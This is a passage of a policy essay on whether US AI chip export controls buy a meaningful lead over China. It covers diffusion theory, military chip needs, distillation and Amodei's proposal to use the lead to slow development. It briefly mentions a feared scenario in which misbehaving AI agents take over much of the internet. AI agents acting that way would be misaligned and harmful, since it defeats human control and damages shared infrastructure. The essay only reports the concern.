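Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first decides much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied earlier industrial revolutions and concluded that the biggest gains went to countries that spread a general technology through their whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another and training the ordinary engineers this required. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, yet American companies put computers to wider use. These changes took decades, so having the best AI model six months early is a small advantage by comparison.

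If Ding is right, much of the contest will take place after China can supply itself, which counts against the controls. There would also be no single decisive date, but the same model can account for that by adding up the months gained or lost each year. With the figures above, the total favors the controls until year twenty, because the early gains are larger than the later losses. This assumes that a month's lead in AI models is worth as much to a factory or a hospital as to a laboratory, which Ding would surely dispute.

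Running AI models also takes chips, so a country needs more compute as it adopts AI more widely. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who now works at Anthropic, makes this argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The controls might then slow the use of AI in China more than they slow Chinese research.

However, a lack of chips has also pushed Chinese laboratories to work hard at making their models cheap to run, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and low cost helps models spread. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune magazine that Chinese models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks.

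Observers disagree about whether the US or China is better at putting AI to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models that are one or two years behind in the meantime, and win by putting them into robots, drones and missiles. It predicts that China will be strongest in such applications. Ding's research, however, found that China has been better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The disagreement may come from looking at different industries, since China has filled its factories with robots but has been slower to adopt cloud computing and business software.

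### What armies need from chips

The US government first justified the controls by their effect on China's military, and whether a temporary lead is enough for that purpose depends on the weapon. A drone that recognises targets carries a small processor, because an H100 uses far too much power. Training the drone's software doesn't take much computing power either. A model with a billion parameters, trained on a trillion pieces of data, needs about 6 × 10^21 operations by the rule of thumb given earlier, which a hundred H100s could do in less than two days. American engineers designed most of today's US nuclear warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, on computers thousands of times slower than one H100. Smugglers could easily supply enough chips for work of this kind.

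Military purchasing records also suggest small quantities. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University, where Bresnick also works, examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Public contracts show only part of what an army buys, and these predate the controls, but they show that the Chinese military wanted American chips.

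Bresnick's own research suggests that chips are only one of the difficulties China's military faces with AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), he read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Chinese defence experts complained about poor data, sensors and communications networks, and doubted whether commanders could trust AI systems in battle. More H200s would not solve those problems, but Bresnick still opposes selling the chips to China.

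Some military work does need the largest models and a great many chips, such as finding unknown flaws in software, running thousands of AI agents against an enemy's networks and sifting a country's intercepted messages. A short lead is most clearly useful for defending against cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says China is expected to match it within months. In those months American companies can use Mythos to find and fix flaws before a Chinese model can find them. Sullivan and Feldman recommend using even a brief lead in this way, to strengthen American and allied defences. The benefit depends on system owners installing the fixes, which many are slow to do.

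A better AI model does not give a country military power by itself. Bauschard notes in *The Race to What?* (2026) that somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units before an AI-guided drone reaches a battlefield. Because China is strong in manufacturing, a lead in models changes the military balance only if it is large or in a field like cyberwarfare, where factories hardly matter.

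### Using the lead to slow down

Some people want to use the time gained from the controls to develop AI more slowly and make it safer. In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Bauschard, Amodei said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smuggling and remote access, and protect models from theft. Kumari reports that he expected these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

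Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and restates his plan to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the essay describes the American advantage as large enough to allow reasonable precautions and asks Congress to pass the three chip bills now attached to the defence bill. For Amodei, then, the chip lead is a large part of what would allow a slowdown.

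ChinaTalk's analysis uses the Institute for Progress's estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling, and that distillation lets China recover about half of that lead. By this rough measure, American laboratories would lose about three months of lead if they gave up half their compute. Tighter controls that doubled the American advantage would add enough time for one 90-day wait.

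Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that models will reach a dangerous level in six more generations. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, and waits of 90 days to a year and a half, more than twice the present lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait.

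A slowdown would also slow China, at least a little. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. When an American company delays a model's release by six months, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to copy its answers, buy cheap versions of its training data or learn which approaches worked. ChinaTalk therefore thinks delaying releases would shrink the lead little or not at all, and might widen it. A limit on compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. However, delaying releases doesn't slow what companies build in private, where Amodei sees much of the danger.

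His timelines are hard to reconcile. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, but his November essay says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That is why he calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial". He also fears that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, while the chip measures would take years to have their full effect. New controls would come too late to provide the lead needed for the slowdown he wants first. That slowdown would have to rely on the existing lead, some of which comes from the controls of 2022 and 2023 and much of the rest from the far larger sums American companies spend on chips.

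American companies might gain time faster by protecting their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Ending distillation altogether would add six and a half months to the lead, according to the Institute for Progress's figures, the same gain as doubling the compute advantage twice more.

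President Trump rejects the idea because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Someone who shares their view can support chip controls as strongly as Amodei does, but would use the lead to stay ahead, and those months couldn't also be used for Amodei's purpose.

### Whether the controls make China race

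The argument for buying time assumes that China will continue at its own pace while it is short of chips. Critics think the controls could make it speed up or act aggressively. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Bauschard replies that Beijing could see a lead of that size as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

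Chinese reactions to the September essay fit this worry. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It is hard to persuade a rival that a slowdown is about safety when the same plan would have Washington cut off its supply of chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the problem to the Biden administration, which helped American companies pursue human-level AI while trying to slow China down.

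China does not yet appear to be racing desperately for superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that if Chinese leaders really believed in superintelligence, they would not be so relaxed about being one or two years behind. Beijing has also turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington approved, which would be odd if it thought the next two years would decide everything. Sullivan and Feldman expect China's behaviour to change at once if the United States reaches superintelligence first.

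The danger therefore grows with the value of the lead. The sooner AI will be decisive, the more a few months are worth to America, and the more reason China has to act before it is too late. The timing model leaves out this potential loss, which could be larger than everything in the table. A war over Taiwan would also stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips, including nearly all of America's supply.

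An agreement between the two governments would reduce the danger. Amodei hopes for one eventually, and Kumari lists the forms Amodei has in mind, from bans on particular dangerous uses to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a deal would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that cheating brought no decisive military advantage. China would have little reason to sign a broad agreement that kept it behind the United States. Washington could offer to relax the chip controls in return, but that would shrink the lead that Amodei relies on to make American restraint safe.
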